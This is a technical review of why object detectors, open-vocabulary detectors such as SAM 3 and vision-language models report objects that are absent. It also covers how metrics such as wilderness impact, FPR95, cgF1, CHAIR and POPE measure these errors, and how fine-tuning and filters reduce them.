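A detector sometimes reports an object where there is only background. Dhamija and colleagues show a detector returning "train" with a score of 0.86 in such a case. The surroundings can cause this error because the features of a region include more than the object. A rectangular box includes whatever lies between the object and the corners, and each feature draws on a wide area of the image, often beyond the box.

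Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested a detector by cutting an object out of one COCO photograph and pasting it into another. They moved an elephant around a picture of a living room and ran a strong Faster R-CNN at each position. In many positions the detector did not report the elephant, and in one it reported a chair. The elephant also affected the detection of objects it did not touch. A cup and a book disappeared from the output, and the label on a chair changed to couch.

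To measure how often other objects are affected, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. For each position, they paired old and new boxes of the same class, added up the overlaps and divided by the number of boxes, after subtracting one for the pasted object. If one of a scene's four detections vanished and the others stayed exactly in place, the score would be 0.75. The table gives the share of positions that scored below each of two cut-offs.

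| Positions counted | Score below 0.5 | Score below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no other object | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Most of the damage came from covering objects up, which would cause problems for any detector. The last row is more surprising because the original objects there were fully visible. With a cut-off of 0.5, losing one object in four does not count, so the 4.5% includes only large changes, while the 9.0% can include boxes that shifted slightly. The formula always leaves out one box for the pasted object, so if the detector misses that object and invents another, the score stays at 1 and the invention is not counted.

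Rosenfeld and colleagues offer several explanations and favour feature interference. In one image, the YOLOv3 detector labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Blanking everything outside the bounding box did not change the label. When they also blanked everything inside the box except the cat, the label changed to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, it became "dog". So pixels that are not part of the cat can change its label, whether they are inside or outside the box.

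Overlap removal may spread the effect. If the pasted object lowers the score of one box, that box may no longer suppress its neighbour, and the neighbour's label then appears in the output. A series of such changes could affect an object on the far side of the image, though Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

Some of these errors may come from the editing, because pasting leaves hard edges that never occur in photographs, and an elephant in a living room is an odd scene. Copying an object to another place in the same photograph avoids the odd combination but leaves the hard edges, and it still produced errors. The detector labeled a cow's foot near a television as a "remote", and the base of a plant near someone's hand as a handbag or a cup. These labels suit the surroundings, which suggests that the detector had learned what tends to appear next to televisions and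 hands.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, studied how surroundings affect recognition without editing any images. They used 57,868 photographs from 20 motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Each camera stays in one place, so its background barely changes. They trained models on photographs from ten locations, then tested them on new photographs from the same locations and from nine others with much the same mix of animals.

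| Model and measure | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on whole images, error | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Classifier on cropped animals, error | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, mAP | 77.1% | 70.2% |

The classifier's error more than doubled at new locations, even when the images were cropped to the animals. Cropping removes most of the background, so background is unlikely to be the whole cause. Some of the new locations also differed in lighting and type of camera. Training on four times as many photographs from the original locations raised accuracy on cropped animals at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

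The detector lost much less. Beery and colleagues count a detection as correct if its box fits, with no mention of species, so the comparison may be between finding an animal and naming it. If so, a new background harms naming more than finding. In one sequence from a new location, the classifier labelled a bobcat "cat" in all three frames, with an average confidence of 0.82, so each frame had one invented cat and one missed bobcat.

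These models are old, but researchers still use the photographs as a test, as *WildIng* (2026) does for models that must work in more than one region. Wu and colleagues studied a newer detector, a YOLOv10 trained on PASCAL VOC, by mapping which parts of an image activated it most strongly. The activity centred on the object when the detector correctly found a listed one, but was often on green, leafy background when it reported a bird that was not there. They conclude that either the features of a bird or its usual surroundings are enough for the detector to report one. Such maps show where the network was active but don't prove that the label depended on those places. Rosenfeld and colleagues' blanking experiment tests that dependence more directly, but with only a single cat.

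### Testing on unlisted objects

Ordinary benchmarks count an invented object as a false positive whether the detector mislabeled an unlisted object or mistook a texture for an object. Their images also contain too few kinds of unlisted objects to test how well a detector rejects them. Dhamija and colleagues argue that scores on these benchmarks therefore overestimate detectors' real-world performance.

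They proposed a separate test, which they describe as the first protocol for open-set object detection, in which a detector trained on a fixed class list also processes images of objects outside the list. They found that Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv2 all often gave unlisted objects a known label with a high score, although training had included background. RetinaNet, for instance, returned "cow" with a score of 0.77 in a picture of unlisted objects. *YOLOOC* (2024) summarises the comparison as showing that detectors with an explicit background class did better on new objects than the other two designs.

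*Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) uses a simple test of this kind. It measures performance on the listed classes with the PASCAL VOC test images and takes unlisted objects from 4,952 COCO images that contain none of those classes. Any VOC label that a detector assigns in the COCO images is therefore wrong.

Dhamija and colleagues' measure for the damage is wilderness impact (WI), which compares precision without and with the unlisted objects:

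WI = closed-set precision / open-set precision − 1

Suppose a detector makes 80 correct and 20 false detections on the ordinary images, for a precision of 0.8. If the unlisted objects cause 60 more false detections, precision falls to 80/160, or 0.5. Wilderness impact is then 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6.

The correct detections cancel out of the formula, which leaves a simpler one that *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) uses:

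WI = false detections caused by unlisted objects / all detections on ordinary images

In the example this is 60/100, or 0.6. The simpler form shows two weaknesses. Doubling the number of images with unlisted objects would roughly double the score, so results are comparable only on the same mix of images. A detector can also lower its score by making more mistakes on ordinary images. With 80 false detections there instead of 20, wilderness impact drops from 0.6 to 60/160, or 0.375, while open-set precision falls from 0.5 to 0.36.

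The result also depends on the threshold, so researchers usually measure it at a fixed recall. *Beyond Known Objects* measures wilderness impact at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of listed objects. This works for a class like "car", but a detector that finds only 40% of wheelchair users may not reach 80% for that class at any threshold.

Absolute open-set error (AOSE) is the number of unlisted objects that the detector gives a listed label. If 50 delivery robots pass the crossing and the detector labels 30 of them "pedestrian" or "wheelchair user", AOSE is 30. *Open World DETR* (2022) reports 5,909 such errors for its method and 10,240 for an earlier one on the same test. Counts from different test sets are hard to compare, because AOSE grows with the size of the test set.

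Someone also has to label the unlisted objects before anyone can count them, which requires deciding what qualifies as an object. A parked bicycle clearly does, but a hubcap or a poster of a face is a less clear case. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes that PASCAL VOC and COCO are not fully annotated, and adds a test on a dataset in which every object has a label. *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023) notes the same problem and introduces two test sets, one with only unlisted objects and one with both listed and unlisted objects.

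Like ordinary scoring, these two measures do not penalize a detector for missing unlisted objects, so it can get a perfect score on either one by treating them all as background. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* makes this point about wilderness impact and adds recall for unknown objects as another measure.

### Filters and FPR95

A developer can leave the detector unchanged and add a filter that discards detections that look unfamiliar. One common filter, based on k-nearest neighbours (KNN), measures how far a detection's features lie from those of known examples. The developer then has to choose the distance beyond which a detection is discarded.

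The standard measure for comparing such filters is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95), where lower is better. The developer sets the filter to keep 95% of detections on images of listed objects, then measures the share of detections on unlisted objects that it also keeps. Suppose the filter keeps 950 of 1,000 detections on listed objects. On images without listed objects, the detector makes 200 detections, all of them false, and the filter keeps 90. FPR95 is 90 out of 200, or 45%.

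Wu and colleagues tested seven filters on a YOLO detector trained on PASCAL VOC. When set to keep 95% of correct detections, the best filter also kept 53% of the false ones, and the worst kept 93%. This measure is called FPR95. Part of this poor result came from the test images.

### Known objects in the "unknown" test images

A common test set for unlisted objects consists of 1,852 photographs from the OpenImages collection. The evaluation counts every detection that passes the filter as a hallucination, on the assumption that no photograph contains an object from the detector's list. Wu and colleagues checked this assumption with a detector trained on more than 500 OpenImages classes and found listed objects in 104 of the photographs. These objects made up 12.75% of the detections for a detector trained on PASCAL VOC and 13.77% for one trained on BDD-100K, so about one in eight counted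 hallucinations was a real object with an acceptable label.

A short lemma gives the size of the effect. If an image contains n overlooked objects from the list and the detector finds each with probability α, the expected number of extra false positives is

α × n

If the test images contain 20 overlooked cars and the detector finds 90% of cars, 18 real cars are wrongly counted as hallucinations. A worse detector that finds only 60% adds 12, so the better detector scores worse because it finds more cars. The lemma leaves out the filter, which would discard a few of these cars by mistake. If the filter keeps 95% of correct detections, about 17 of the 18 would remain.

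Overlooked objects also distort the comparison of filters, because a good filter should keep a detection of a real car. Wu and colleagues estimate that these objects raised FPR95 by 9.85 percentage points in the PASCAL VOC test and 5.58 in the BDD-100K test.

The images that developers use to set the filter have a corresponding problem. They should contain only listed objects, but Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD-100K images and 8.7% of the PASCAL VOC images contain at least one unlisted object. Their examples include penguins and camels. If the detector labels a camel "horse" and the filter rejects it, the rejection is correct, but the evaluation counts it as an error.

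Suppose the detector makes 1,000 detections on these images, 40 of them on unlabelled camels, and the filter may reject 5%, or 50 detections. If the camels get the highest unfamiliarity scores, they account for 40 of the 50 rejections, leaving only ten for real horses. With correct labels, the filter could reject all 40 camels plus 5% of the other 960 detections, or 88 in total. The missing labels therefore make the filter too lenient, and it lets more false detections through in use.

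Wu and colleagues used another detector to estimate that unlisted objects made up about 4% of all objects in the BDD-100K images and nearly 6% in the PASCAL VOC images, because checking nearly 200,000 predictions by hand was impractical. Both figures are close to the full 5% allowance, although a detector won't react to every unlisted object.

Unusual members of the listed classes also loosen the filter. Some birds in PASCAL VOC have such rare shapes or colours that the filter rates them as less familiar than most unlisted objects. When Wu and colleagues excluded these outliers, the FPR95 of the KNN filter fell from 54% to 45%. They recommend reporting both figures. The lower figure doesn't count the unusual birds that the stricter filter will discard in use. Such a filter would also discard the pedestrian in a mascot costume at the crossing, so a filter meant to stop inventions can cause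 rare-object erasure.

Wu and colleagues built two test sets of 1,000 OpenImages photographs each. The "Near" photographs contain objects that resemble the listed classes, and the "Far" photographs contain very different objects or no nameable objects. To exclude listed objects, they ran a detector prompted with the names of the listed classes and discarded every photograph in which it found one. The test sets could still contain listed objects that this detector missed.

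### Training on look-alikes

Filters act after the detector has made its mistake. Wu and colleagues also changed the detector itself, by continuing its training with pictures of unlisted objects that resemble the listed ones. They asked a language model to suggest suitable categories for each class and took about 2,000 pictures from another collection, Caltech 256. During this fine-tuning, the detector sees the original training images as before, but everything in the new pictures counts as background:

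total loss = loss on original images + λ × loss on look-alikes

The factor λ sets how strongly the look-alikes affect training. For the crossing, a developer could use pictures of prams, shopping trolleys and delivery carts as look-alikes. The detector would then have to learn which features distinguish a wheelchair user from other things on small wheels. This might also help with wheeled objects that were not in the pictures.

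They tried this with YOLOv10, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based RT-DETR, each trained on PASCAL VOC and on BDD-100K. The table shows the total false detections across the 1,000 Near and 1,000 Far images. The threshold for YOLOv10 was 0.25.

| Detector and training data | Original | KNN filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Reduction with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 | 86% |
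| YOLOv10, BDD | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 | 91% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 | 1,797 | 963 | 72% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 | 91% |
| RT-DETR, VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 | 1,930 | 856 | 78% |
| RT-DETR, BDD | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 | 82% |

The paper's summary attributes a 91% reduction for YOLO on BDD-100K to fine-tuning, but that figure includes the filter. Fine-tuning alone achieved 84% there, and between 48% and 85% across the six settings. It beat the filter alone in every setting, though only barely for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC. Even with fine-tuning and the filter combined, Faster R-CNN made 963 false detections in 2,000 images there, or nearly one for every two images.

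FPR95 would have hidden much of this improvement. On the Near images, the filter let through 363 of the 701 false detections (52%) from the original YOLOv10 trained on BDD-100K, and 80 of 133 (60%) after fine-tuning. The combined system therefore looks worse by FPR95, although it reports fewer than a quarter as many false objects. Fine-tuning had presumably removed the easier false detections and left the filter with the harder ones.

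Wu and colleagues report that ordinary accuracy fell by about one percentage point of mAP for YOLOv10 on BDD-100K, and their tables show 26.3% before fine-tuning and 25.6% after. Accuracy on small and heavily hidden objects also changed little, but it was already so low (2.8% mAP for small objects) that it could not have fallen much. Because these figures are averaged over classes, they do not show whether rare classes lost more than the rest. They could have, because training on look-alikes lowers the scores of regions that resemble a listed class, and a class with 100 examples has few examples to raise those scores again. Separately, the filter is set so that it discards about 5% of correct detections.

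The choice of look-alikes involves a similar trade-off. In a smaller experiment, Wu and colleagues used a model that relates words to pictures to rank candidate categories by how similar their names were to the listed classes. Without fine-tuning, the detector in this comparison made 770 false detections on the Near images and reached an mAP of 26.3%. Fine-tuning on the closest categories reduced false detections to 143 and mAP to 24.6%. Fine-tuning on the most distant categories reduced them to 226 and 25.2%.

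A developer who already knows which object triggers false detections needs far fewer pictures. The BDD-100K detector often labelled horses "pedestrian". Fine-tuning it on 100 pictures of horses cut the number of false pedestrians in about 900 other horse pictures from over 1,000 to about 300. In a further test, fine-tuning on 64 pictures removed more than 60% of all false detections on horses, and 200 pictures removed more than 80%. Adding more pictures after that helped little. The city could use the same approach if its detector mistakes one company's delivery robots for wheelchair users, but somebody has to notice the error first.

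The errors that remained after both fine-tuning and filtering show the same causes as before. With YOLOv10 on PASCAL VOC, the detector labelled a white tiger cub "cat" and a narrow bench "chair" because they look very much like those listed classes. It labelled a monkey on green grass "bird" and an offshore drilling platform "boat", probably because of the grass and the sea. It also labelled a plant with the posture of a bird "bird" and a sculpture of a bear in clothes "person", seemingly because of their shape alone.

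## Why do models prompted with language report things that are absent?

With an open-vocabulary detector, the city no longer has to fit every object at the crossing into a fixed list of classes. An operator types "delivery robot" and the detector looks for delivery robots. But the detector has to run that prompt on every frame, and in most frames the correct output is no box. Many of these models have had little training in returning no boxes.

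### Learning where a thing is, but not whether it is there

An open-vocabulary detector converts a phrase and an image into vectors and compares them. In a common design, slots called object queries each produce a box and a score for how well its contents match the phrase. Developers train such models largely on captioned and labelled images, and people who caption or label an image mostly name things that are in it.

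The cross-entropy argument about rare classes applies here too. Training moves a model's estimate that the named object is present towards the share of similar training examples in which it was present. If every training prompt names something in the image, that share is always 1, and the model can ignore whether the object is present without increasing its training loss. It still has to learn location, because a box on a car is wrong when the prompt is "wheelchair". So it learns to find the best match in the image. Given the prompt "wheelchair" and an image of two cars and a shopping trolley, it will tend to box the trolley.

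Most training sets include some prompts for absent things, so real detectors do not always return a box when the prompted object is absent, but they do so often enough to matter. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) tested two detectors on 30 COCO classes, using the ordinary name of each class as the prompt. When the prompts covered only classes present in the image, AP at an overlap cut-off of 0.5 was 83.3% for Grounding DINO and 62.3% for OWL-ViT. When they covered all 30 classes in every image, AP fell to 59.0% for Grounding DINO and 50.1% for OWL-ViT. Thakur and Singhal attribute the lower scores to the prompts for absent classes.

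A smaller test on 100 images used only prompts for absent classes. OWL-ViT returned at least one box with a score of 0.10 or more for 649 of 17,947 prompts, or 3.6%. At that rate, if a camera took ten frames per second, a single prompt for something that never appears would produce false boxes in about 1,300 of the 36,000 frames taken each hour. A higher threshold would remove some of these false boxes, but also some correct ones.

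### When the wording changes the result

Users of an open-vocabulary detector also have to choose how to word each class. Thakur and Singhal tried several equivalent wordings for each class, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "a photo of a bicycle", on images that contained the class. The table shows AP on 30 LVIS classes at an overlap cut-off of 0.5. For the last two columns, they took the best and worst wording for each class and averaged over classes.

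| Detector | Average wording | Best wording | Worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 51.6% | 64.9% | 35.0% |
| OWL-ViT | 39.8% | 44.5% | 32.3% |
| OWLv2 | 71.6% | 73.8% | 68.7% |
| YOLO-World | 49.7% | 55.6% | 42.7% |

No single prompt wording suits every detector. Adding "a photo of a" before the class name lowered Grounding DINO's average from 62.3% to 35.5% but raised OWL-ViT's from 39.5% to 43.9%. OWLv2's results hardly changed with the wording, so prompting with text does not inherently make a detector sensitive to wording.

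Changing the wording of a prompt often changes only the score a model gives a box. In one picture, OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person for both "human" and "person", but scored it 0.087 for "human" and 0.199 for "person". A threshold of 0.10 would therefore discard the box when the prompt is "human". Wording affects false boxes in the same way. In the test on absent classes, 176 of 2,799 image-class pairs produced a false box under some wordings but not others.

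The gap between the best and worst wordings overstates what a typical user would notice, because it grows with the number of wordings tried. With two wordings drawn at random for each class, Grounding DINO's gap on LVIS fell from 29.9 to 16.8 points. Some classes also had very few images. YOLO-World's largest gap, 73 points for "stepladder", was measured on five images.

An operator can try several wordings of a prompt and favour boxes that recur across them. Thakur and Singhal found that this raised Grounding DINO's AP on LVIS from an average of 51.6% to 56.6% but lowered OWLv2's from 71.6% to 69.2%. The method also requires a separate run of the detector for each wording.

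Negation is a harder problem. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *What "Not" to Detect*, show detectors returning the same boxes for "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard". One reason they give is that negation words are rare in training captions. These words make up about 0.08% of the words in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images, and 0.04% in the smaller Flickr30k. The other reason is that the software that splits text into units separates "not" from the word it modifies, and the detector then gives "not" little weight.

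Ordinary AP can hide this failure. If a detector boxes every dog for both "black dog" and "dog that is not black", it gets credit for finding all the right dogs each time. On a benchmark of described objects, Grounding DINO's ordinary AP was slightly higher for descriptions of something absent (22.5%) than for the rest (20.1%). A stricter version of the score removes overlapping boxes that the detector returns for two contradictory descriptions.

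Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 91,110 captions describing something as absent, some correctly and some incorrectly, and fine-tuned Grounding DINO on them. They also merged each negation word with the word it modifies, giving the negation twice the weight. The scores rose to 29.7% for descriptions of absence and 26.4% for other descriptions. Since both rose by similar amounts, much of the gain probably came from better handling of descriptions in general. On a different benchmark, the stricter score rose by up to 10.8 points, which is better evidence that the model had learned something about negation.

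### How SAM 3 separates the two questions

The SAM 3 model handles presence and location separately. Its 200 object queries each propose a box, a mask and a score. Carion and colleagues added a presence token, which estimates whether the named thing is anywhere in the image. They argue that the two tasks conflict, because recognising a thing often requires context from the whole image, whereas placing a box depends on local detail.

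The final score of each object query is a product:

P(query matches phrase) = P(query matches phrase | phrase is in the image) × P(phrase is in the image)

SAM 3 computes each query's final score by multiplying its local score by a presence score that all 200 queries share. It normally keeps detections with a final score of at least 0.5.

Training follows the same division. When an image does not contain the named object, training corrects only the presence score. It therefore does not discourage a high local score for the best match in that image, and only the presence score can reject the match. Carion and colleagues also tried the usual approach, which pushes down all local scores on such images, and it did slightly worse.

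Training the presence score requires prompts for absent things, but the model learns little from easy ones. At the crossing, a presence score of 0.001 for "giraffe" gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.001, while a score of 0.8 for "stroller", caused by a shopping trolley, gives a loss of 1.6. Carion and colleagues therefore used hard negatives, which they define as phrases for which an earlier version of SAM 3 had outlined something even though the thing named was absent. A language model proposed candidates, and further models confirmed that the thing was absent. On a set of food images, this cut the annotators' time per absent phrase from 71 seconds to 6. In the main human-checked training collection, 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs are negative.

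### Scoring presence and location

Carion and colleagues measure the two abilities separately as well. For presence, each pair of image and phrase is a yes-or-no question, which gives a count of correct rejections that ordinary detection scoring lacks. The measure is the image-level Matthews correlation coefficient (IL_MCC). With TP and FP for true and false positives, and TN and FN for true and false negatives, it is

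IL_MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

IL_MCC runs from −1 to 1, and guessing scores about 0. Suppose 100 of 1,000 frames contain a wheelchair user, and the detector reports a wheelchair user in 80 of those frames and in 90 of the other 900. Its answers are right 89% of the time, but its IL_MCC is 0.56. A detector that always answers "no" would be right 90% of the time, but its IL_MCC would be 0 by convention.

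For location, they calculate an F1 score for the masks, using only images that contain the named thing and pooling all objects. They call this pmF1, for positive micro F1. The main metric, classification-gated F1, combines the two:

cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × IL_MCC

If the detector in the example has a pmF1 of 0.70, its cgF1 is 39. Because cgF1 is a product, very different systems can get the same score. A model with a pmF1 of 0.9 and an IL_MCC of 0.5 scores 45, and so does a model with the two values swapped, but the first would raise far more false alarms or miss the object entirely in far more frames.

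The separate figures are more informative, as a test of hard negatives shows. Carion and colleagues trained smaller versions of the model with different numbers of hard negatives per image (pmF1 is in per cent):

| Hard negatives per image | IL_MCC | pmF1 | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 | 41.8 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |

Performance on images that contained the object hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from better judgement of whether the object was there. This is strong, direct evidence that a model can learn where things are without learning whether they are present. Most of the gain came from the first five negatives.

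The presence token made less difference. In another set of training runs, adding it raised IL_MCC from 0.77 to 0.82 and cgF1 from 50.7 to 52.2, while pmF1 fell from 65.4% to 63.4%. The lower pmF1 could mean that the presence score suppressed some real objects.

People are still better at both tasks. The benchmark, SA-Co/Gold, contains hard negatives, and three people annotated each image-phrase pair. A phrase such as "large circular shape" can have several valid readings, so the scoring compares each prediction with the annotation that fits it best.

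| System | IL_MCC | pmF1 | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 65.9 | 54.0 |
| SAM 3, presence score from a second model | 0.86 | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| The same, with bad masks removed by a third model | 0.87 | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| People (estimate) | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |

The second model is a vision-language model that Carion and colleagues trained to check whether annotators had marked every instance of a phrase. They gave it an image with no marks, so an answer of "not complete" meant the object was present. Replacing SAM 3's presence score with this answer gained 7.2 points. Part of the gain was in pmF1, which covers only images that contain the object, so SAM 3's presence score had been suppressing correct masks.

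Other models scored much lower on the benchmark, with OWLv2 at 24.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 13.0 and Grounding DINO at 3.3. The comparison favours SAM 3, because the developers built its main training collection with the same process as the benchmark. On LVIS, SAM 3 led by only about two points in this metric.

### When the presence score is wrong

Suppose an operator prompts SAM 3 with "wheelchair user", and the best match in the frame gets a local score of 0.9. If the presence score is 0.1, the final score is the product of the two, 0.09, and the detection is discarded. The product rule prevents a false report if the match is a shopping trolley, but it removes a correct detection if the match is a wheelchair user.

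No local score can exceed 1, so a presence score below 0.5 blocks the detection of every wheelchair user in the frame. Suppose five wheelchair users wait at the kerb and a detector misses each one 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all five is 1 in 100,000. If the misses all come from the shared presence score, the chance is 1 in 10. Recall is 90% in both cases, but a crossing light that needs to detect only one of the five works far better when the misses are independent.

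Rare and unusual objects are probably the most likely to be missed. When an image gives little evidence either way, training pulls the presence score towards the share of positive examples, which is 11.5% in the collection with 88.5% negatives. The hard negatives that prevent inventions could therefore also make the model miss unfamiliar objects. pmF1 stayed nearly constant in the experiment on hard negatives, which suggests little harm on average, but there could still be losses on rare phrases.

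Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, found such losses with unusual concepts and called the effect the presence veto. They ran SAM 3 without further training on images that all contained what the prompt named. The model returned a detection in 99% of images in a typical test with ordinary object names, but in 2% of images in a collection of photographs of hidden animals when the prompt was "camouflaged object".

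They then set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else. The overlap (IoU) between SAM 3's output and the true outlines of the hidden animals rose from 0.010 to 0.469, so the model had found many of the animals and then discarded them. The wording of the prompt mattered here too. SAM 3 accepted "glass" in 93% of a set of images of transparent objects but "see-through object" in only 1%. A second output, which they read before the presence score affects it, matched the true outlines about equally well for the two phrases, with IoUs of 0.88 and 0.84.

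Leaving the presence score at 1 would give SAM 3 no way to reject absent things. Every image in these comparisons contained the prompted concept, so they measure the benefit of the change but not how often it would make the model report something absent. Carion and colleagues recommend setting the score to 1 only when the user already knows that the thing is present, for example when counting objects. "Camouflaged object" is also an odd prompt, since it describes how an animal relates to its surroundings. Prompting with the animals' names did much better on the same photographs, at 67%.

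Models can also misjudge which objects are present when prompted with ordinary class names. In *TAG*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran SAM 3 on photographs, street scenes and aerial images. In one case it outlined a cushion almost perfectly but called it a pillow. In another, it suppressed a plainly visible vehicle because the score for the right class was too low. To find out which part of the model was at fault, they replaced parts of its output with the correct answer. Correcting the classes of SAM 3's masks raised the average IoU on ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, by 47.2 points. Using perfect masks with SAM 3's own class scores lowered the result.

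No real system has access to the correct classes, so 47.2 points is an upper limit, but part of it is achievable in practice. Zhu and colleagues trained a small add-on on lists of the classes present in each image, without outlines. Average IoU rose by 20.8 points with lists made by people and by 16.8 with lists made by a vision-language model.

### Fine-tuning on present objects only

When a company fine-tunes SAM 3 on its own images, the model can lose its ability to reject absent objects without the company noticing. Ordinary annotation files list the objects in each image, so prompts made from those labels name only objects that are present. Malaisree, Youwai and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *SAM3-LoRA*, where they fine-tuned SAM 3 to find cracks, crumbling concrete and water leaks in tunnel linings. The presence score stopped depending on the text, and the model returned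 the crack even when they typed "car".

The three defect prompts still worked, and a test limited to defects that are present could not have revealed the problem. The argument about training shares predicts this result when there are no negative examples.

The remedy needs no new labels. For every image, training also includes a prompt for each defect that the annotators did not mark there, with an empty result as the correct answer. Choosing these prompts at random was not enough, because the model then marked the same region for all three defects. Up to three more prompts per image name everyday things, such as "person" or "bicycle", from a list of twenty. The software removes any word that also occurs in the name of a defect, because pairing the prompt "water" with an empty result on an image of a leak would teach the model to ignore leaks.

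Malaisree and colleagues leave the text encoder unchanged, which already places "plane" close to "car" and far from "crack". They therefore expect the model to reject unfamiliar words as well, and to keep returning cracks for "fracture" and "gap". All ten of their metrics use prompts for defects that are present, so none of them tests rejection, and the claim that the remedy restores it rests on their description. The remedy also has a drawback for rare objects, because a wheelchair user whom annotators overlooked becomes a negative example. This happens in the training of ordinary detectors too, and here it happens on every pass through the data.

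### Why vision-language models name absent objects

A vision-language model that describes a picture writes one piece of text at a time. Each new word depends on the image and on everything the model has already written. Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

P(word | image, text so far) ∝ P(image | word, text so far) × P(word | text so far)

The last factor acts like class frequency in a detector, except that it changes with every word. Suppose the model has written "a woman pushing a". If "stroller" follows these words 20 times as often as "wheelchair" in the training text, and the image favours a wheelchair by 5 to 1, the odds are 4 to 1 for "stroller". The model then has an 80% probability of writing "stroller", which would both invent a stroller and miss the wheelchair.

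Even without a grammatical cue, a model may report an absent object because that object often occurs with others the model has already named. Captions that mention a plate and a knife usually go on to mention a fork, so a model that has named the first two may add a fork even if the image shows none. The mistaken word then becomes part of the text the model continues from, and further errors can follow. After a model wrongly writes "stroller", for example, its next sentence may well describe a baby.

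Models can invent objects without giving the image less attention. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) examined attention weights, which indicate how much each part of the input contributes to the next word, in captions that LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, wrote for 5,000 COCO images. When words at the same position in the caption were compared, those for invented objects had as much attention on the image as those for real objects, or more, at most positions. Averaged over all positions, however, the words for real objects had more.

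The reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Attention to the image falls as the caption gets longer, and invented objects tend to come later. In a made-up example, attention is 10 for real objects early in a caption and 4 late, and 11 and 5 for invented ones. If 80% of real objects and 20% of invented ones come early, the averages are 8.8 for real objects and 6.2 for invented ones, so real objects seem to get more attention although they get less at each position. Real objects also tend to appear more than once in a caption, and repeated mentions get less attention. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, most of the difference disappeared. So a model can attend to the image and still name something that is not in it.

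Captions tend to mention the largest and clearest objects first and the small and doubtful ones last. So the fact that invented objects appear later doesn't prove that longer text causes them.

### CHAIR, POPE and current results

The classic measure for captions is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. The software looks for words that name one of COCO's 80 classes, including synonyms, and checks each against the objects that annotators labelled in the image. It reports two ratios:

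- invented object mentions / all object mentions
- captions with at least one invented object / all captions

If a caption of the crossing mentions a person, a car, a traffic light and a dog, but there is no dog, the first ratio is 25%. CHAIR does not penalise omissions, so a caption that mentions only the car scores 0%, and a model can lower its score by writing less.

POPE, published in 2023, replaces captions with questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?". Half of the questions concern objects that are present. The other half concern absent objects, chosen at random, from the most frequent classes, or from the classes that most often occur together with objects in the image. The last kind are hard negatives and directly test the effect of co-occurrence. A model that always answers "yes" is right half of the time, so researchers also report how often each model answers "yes". POPE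 avoids the problem of caption length, but it doesn't measure whether a model would mention a dog unprompted.

Newer models invent far fewer objects in captions. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, had five models each describe 2,000 COCO images in detail. The middle column of the table gives the share of claimed objects that were absent, and the last column gives the share of all object mentions that made no claim of presence.

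| Model | Invented objects | Mentions without a claim |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.2% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 5.7% | 4.4% |

All five are small open models, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest commercial ones. The figures also cover only COCO's 80 common classes, and a model that never invents those objects might still invent others, such as wheelchairs.

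The last column is the basis of an objection to CHAIR and similar measures. A caption can name an object without saying that it is there. Hsu and colleagues distinguish four cases:

- a picture of the object ("a painting of a ship")
- a purpose ("a bench for people to sit on")
- a denial ("no cars are visible")
- a guess ("possibly a remote control")

CHAIR counted about half of such mentions as hallucinations. In most of the other cases, the object happened to be in the image, so CHAIR did not count the mention. THRONE, a newer measure in which a language model judges whether the caption implies that the object exists, handled denials well but also counted about half of all such mentions as hallucinations.

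The objection matters more as models improve. Of 1,000 object mentions by LLaVA-1.5, about 278 are invented and 13 make no claim, so wrongly counting half of the 13 as invented changes the total little. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures are about 63 and 50, so the same error adds 25 false hallucinations to the 63 real ones. A developer could then improve the score by training the model to express less doubt, which would make its captions worse.

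The labels are open to dispute. GPT-4o decided from the text alone which mentions made a claim, and two people who checked 250 of them agreed with it about 91% of the time. Guesses were the least clear case, because a model that adds "possibly a dog" to every caption is arguably making a kind of error too, even if it never claims there is a dog.

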